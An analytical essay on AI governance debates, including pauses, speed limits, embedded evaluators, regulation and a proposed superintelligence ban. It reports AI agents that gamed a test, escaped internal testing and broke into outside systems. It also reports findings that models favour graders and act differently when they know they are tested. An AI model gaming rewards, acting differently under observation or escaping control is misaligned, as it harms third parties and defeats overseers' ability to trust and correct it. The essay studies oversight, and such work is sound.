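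The incident resembles OpenAI's old boat-racing program, which collected points by going round in circles instead of racing. Here too, the researchers set a test, and the system apparently pursued the result in a way they had not meant to allow. Russell and Tallinn had warned about this kind of failure when the examples were mostly video games and hypothetical cars. But the incident doesn't test Russell's remedy, because the leading laboratories still train their models largely by reward. Under his remedy, an agent unsure whether its makers wanted it to attack a stranger's computers would have had a reason to stop and ask.

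Researchers have learned more about how training by reward goes wrong. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, summarises several studies that Apollo carried out with OpenAI. The studies found that as such training progresses, a model can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. They also found that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. This weakens any assurance based on tests, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently afterwards.

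Researchers can now observe these faults in real systems, which is progress. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that studying the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He therefore thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. If he is right, Etzioni had a point in saying it was too early to spend so much time on the problem.

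But waiting is risky by Amodei's own forecast. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet, and he wants slower progress to provide an extra year or two for alignment research. By his estimates, the time between models becoming useful to study and becoming very dangerous is too short for that research. Harris had warned of this shortage of time, although he could not say how starting research early would help.

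Reuters reported that in September OpenAI also shelved the planned public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The tests worked in this case, but a developer can still run a shelved model in-house, and the July agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them internally.

### Slowing down

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy closely matches Bostrom's reasoning on the panel, where he expected that only a developer with a comfortable lead would be able to wait. It also shows that a company that promises to wait whatever its rivals do can later drop that promise.

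OpenAI then paused without an obvious lead. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* says OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. The company paused training again in September, after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. This is some evidence against Bostrom, since Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that same month that Anthropic was winning the race. But OpenAI had just had a public accident, and a company that would lose customers or face lawsuits by carrying on has more reason to stop than one with only a theoretical worry.

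Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, without stopping training, and set out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Among the panelists, Musk replied that "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he backed no specific policy. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, and he linked it to his own proposal for a standards body. His answer fits what he had said on stage in 2017. Musk gave up little by agreeing, since his company had made no plan to slow down and he had opposed the standards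 body Hassabis proposed.

Anthropic acted on the essay in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives the delay as at least six weeks and says no accident caused it. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

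Six weeks is about half of three months, the least that Bostrom's "few months" could mean, and a twenty-sixth of the three years Hassabis mentioned. A hundred extra engineers can do a lot in that time if safety mainly takes careful work, such as fixing security holes, but probably not if it takes an idea that nobody has had yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

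The delay is also weak evidence that a developer will accept a serious loss for safety. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. A fuller Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, says Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though the company had other good news that day. It also cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower pace suits the laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last.

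The agreement Hassabis wanted faces a legal obstacle that written accounts of the panel do not mention. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, a court may treat them as a cartel. Amodei asked for government help with this, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Altman said the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start safety work. That is probably true of sharing test methods but doubtful for a shared limit on how fast they improve their products.

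### What a speed limit would do

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed that American law limit how fast AI can improve AI. UA.News reports that under the proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Regulators could extend the wait considerably, and there would be some exemptions for safety work.

The earlier case, in which every doubling of research speed needs the same work and ten doublings take two years, gives a rough idea of what Amodei's rule would achieve. Researchers would have to begin each stage with older models. If they kept working with those during the wait, the ten doublings would take about 30 months with a 60-day limit and 32 months with a 90-day limit, instead of 24, which is a useful but modest gain.

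The rule would do much less against a takeoff like the one Musk described. If the first doubling took three and a half days, all ten would take a week without the rule. With the rule, the first system could still do each doubling by itself in three and a half days and finish the tenth after five weeks, before the first waiting period ended. So the waiting period would have to be far longer in a fast takeoff, and a regulator would have only days to notice that.

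OpenAI responded within hours with a different kind of limit. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed a cap on how far a superintelligence may surpass human abilities, which would rise as safety methods improved. To move up a level, a developer would have to show that it could reliably protect against that level's risks, starting with making sure people can see and understand what the model is doing. The result would be a deliberately slow takeoff, which Bostrom had wanted but hardly expected.

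The cap requires a way to measure how clever a model is. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. Selman's point about uneven progress suggests that two models with the same score might differ greatly in their ability to break into computers, and regulators would care much more about that ability than about average performance.

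### Evaluators inside the companies

An agreement to slow down needs someone to check that signatories keep it. Amodei's first step was to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", as some banks have supervisors who work alongside their staff. Evaluators who are always present could notice a sprint that inspectors visiting twice a year would miss, and could also see models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

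Altman promised the same access on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Both companies have since let evaluators in. The table lists the terms reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (Reuters, via NDTV), *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce), and by Apollo Research.

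| Company | Evaluator | Task or access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit | Six people with access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a nonprofit | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
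| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for models that covertly undermine control | OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff they can speak to |
| OpenAI | METR | Assesses the largest training run by reward so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
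| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, though not yet with its other evaluators. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what they hide. Reuters earlier reported that both companies wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, for fear of losing trade secrets, so the evaluators seem to have won some concessions by bargaining.

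OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but said the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

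The rules on publication matter as much as access. Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trivial detail or evidence of a dangerous model.

The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had announced that the company and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding it and no standards for what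 evaluators should see or how they should report. A consultancy that hopes to sell evaluation to several laboratories has a reason to avoid a reputation for harsh reports, and perhaps for weak ones too.

All this goes further than the Asilomar principle on cutting corners, which provided for no inspector. But an inspection of six weeks or four months can find faults without showing that a system is safe, and Hassabis had thought that verification might take years.

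### Regulation and the call for a ban

Musk told the panel that regulation of AI would come, and it has come unevenly. According to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*, President Trump rejected Amodei's idea within two days and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Later that month, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

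The accord may even have lowered the standard. OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, presents the programme as a way to meet the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that it does not mention the stronger promise Altman made two and a half weeks before the accord. A company that can satisfy the government with four limited assessments has less reason to offer employee-like access.

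The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, by demanding information and fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This is the nearest thing to the AI regulators that Musk compared with those for cars and drugs. But the rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test at an American company.

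American states can also act after an accident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit may make the next developer more careful, but Musk had wanted government to act early, and a lawsuit would be useless after an accident that left nobody to sue.

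In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for more than the accord contains. His proposed law would make developers assess risks before each training run and before release, submit to government or licensed auditors, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also let a regulator block the release of a model that was too dangerous and let states set stricter rules. OpenAI's proposal did not specify what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

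Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he notes that Amodei is winning the race he wants to slow. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok answered this sort of criticism by arguing that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic itself. But he has not said where the cutoff should be, and a company that catches up later would face costs that Anthropic did not have when it was small.

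In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 conference, went beyond regulation and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Russell signed the statement. A prohibition can work only if governments can at least hold superintelligence back, and Harris had doubted at TED that they could.

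Tegmark defended the statement in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had helped write the administration's AI plan. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution republished the debate as *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?* Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want, such as one that solved the outstanding problems of mathematics. Tegmark answered that the law need not define it, and would instead require a company to show independent experts that its system would not cause unacceptable harm, as drug companies do.

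Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but it harmed around 10,000 worldwide and very few in the United States. The true history supports his argument better, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, prevented most of the harm there by refusing to approve the drug without better evidence.

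Ball's stronger objection was that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that, and its monopoly would be the "restricted and unified" arrangement that one panelist had considered. Tegmark's reply about drugs does not fully answer this objection, because a company can test a new drug on a few hundred volunteers and stop if they fall ill, while a trial of a superintelligence might endanger everyone. The evidence would have to come from tests on weaker systems, and the models' awareness of being tested makes those tests harder to trust.

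### Wide access and keeping up

Musk wanted everyone to have AI so that nobody could become a dictator with it. Open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, come closest to this because their users do not depend on the developer's permission. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, took a similar position in his answer to Amodei. He backed independent auditors but wanted open models to be able to thrive alongside closed ones, and said that a handful of organisations must not control the technology.

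Wide access and a slowdown conflict. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, a six-week delay at every closed laboratory shortens the gap to four and a half months unless the open developers wait as well. A shorter gap spreads power, as Musk wished, but gives defenders less time to prepare before an ability becomes available to everybody. No regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. The cutoff in Amodei's law will determine whether developers of open models have to comply at all.

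Musk was relying on neural interfaces to help people keep up with the machines, but these still have too few users to test his idea. The investigation of the July incident gives a more useful indication of how well people keep up without them. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they rated as much worse than those of human researchers.

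One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often lacked key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also admitted that there were no good methods for overseeing many AI agents working together. Musk had told the panel that people's bandwidth was most limited when sending information out. The investigators instead had trouble taking information in, and a faster link to the brain would not have made the agents' analyses more accurate.
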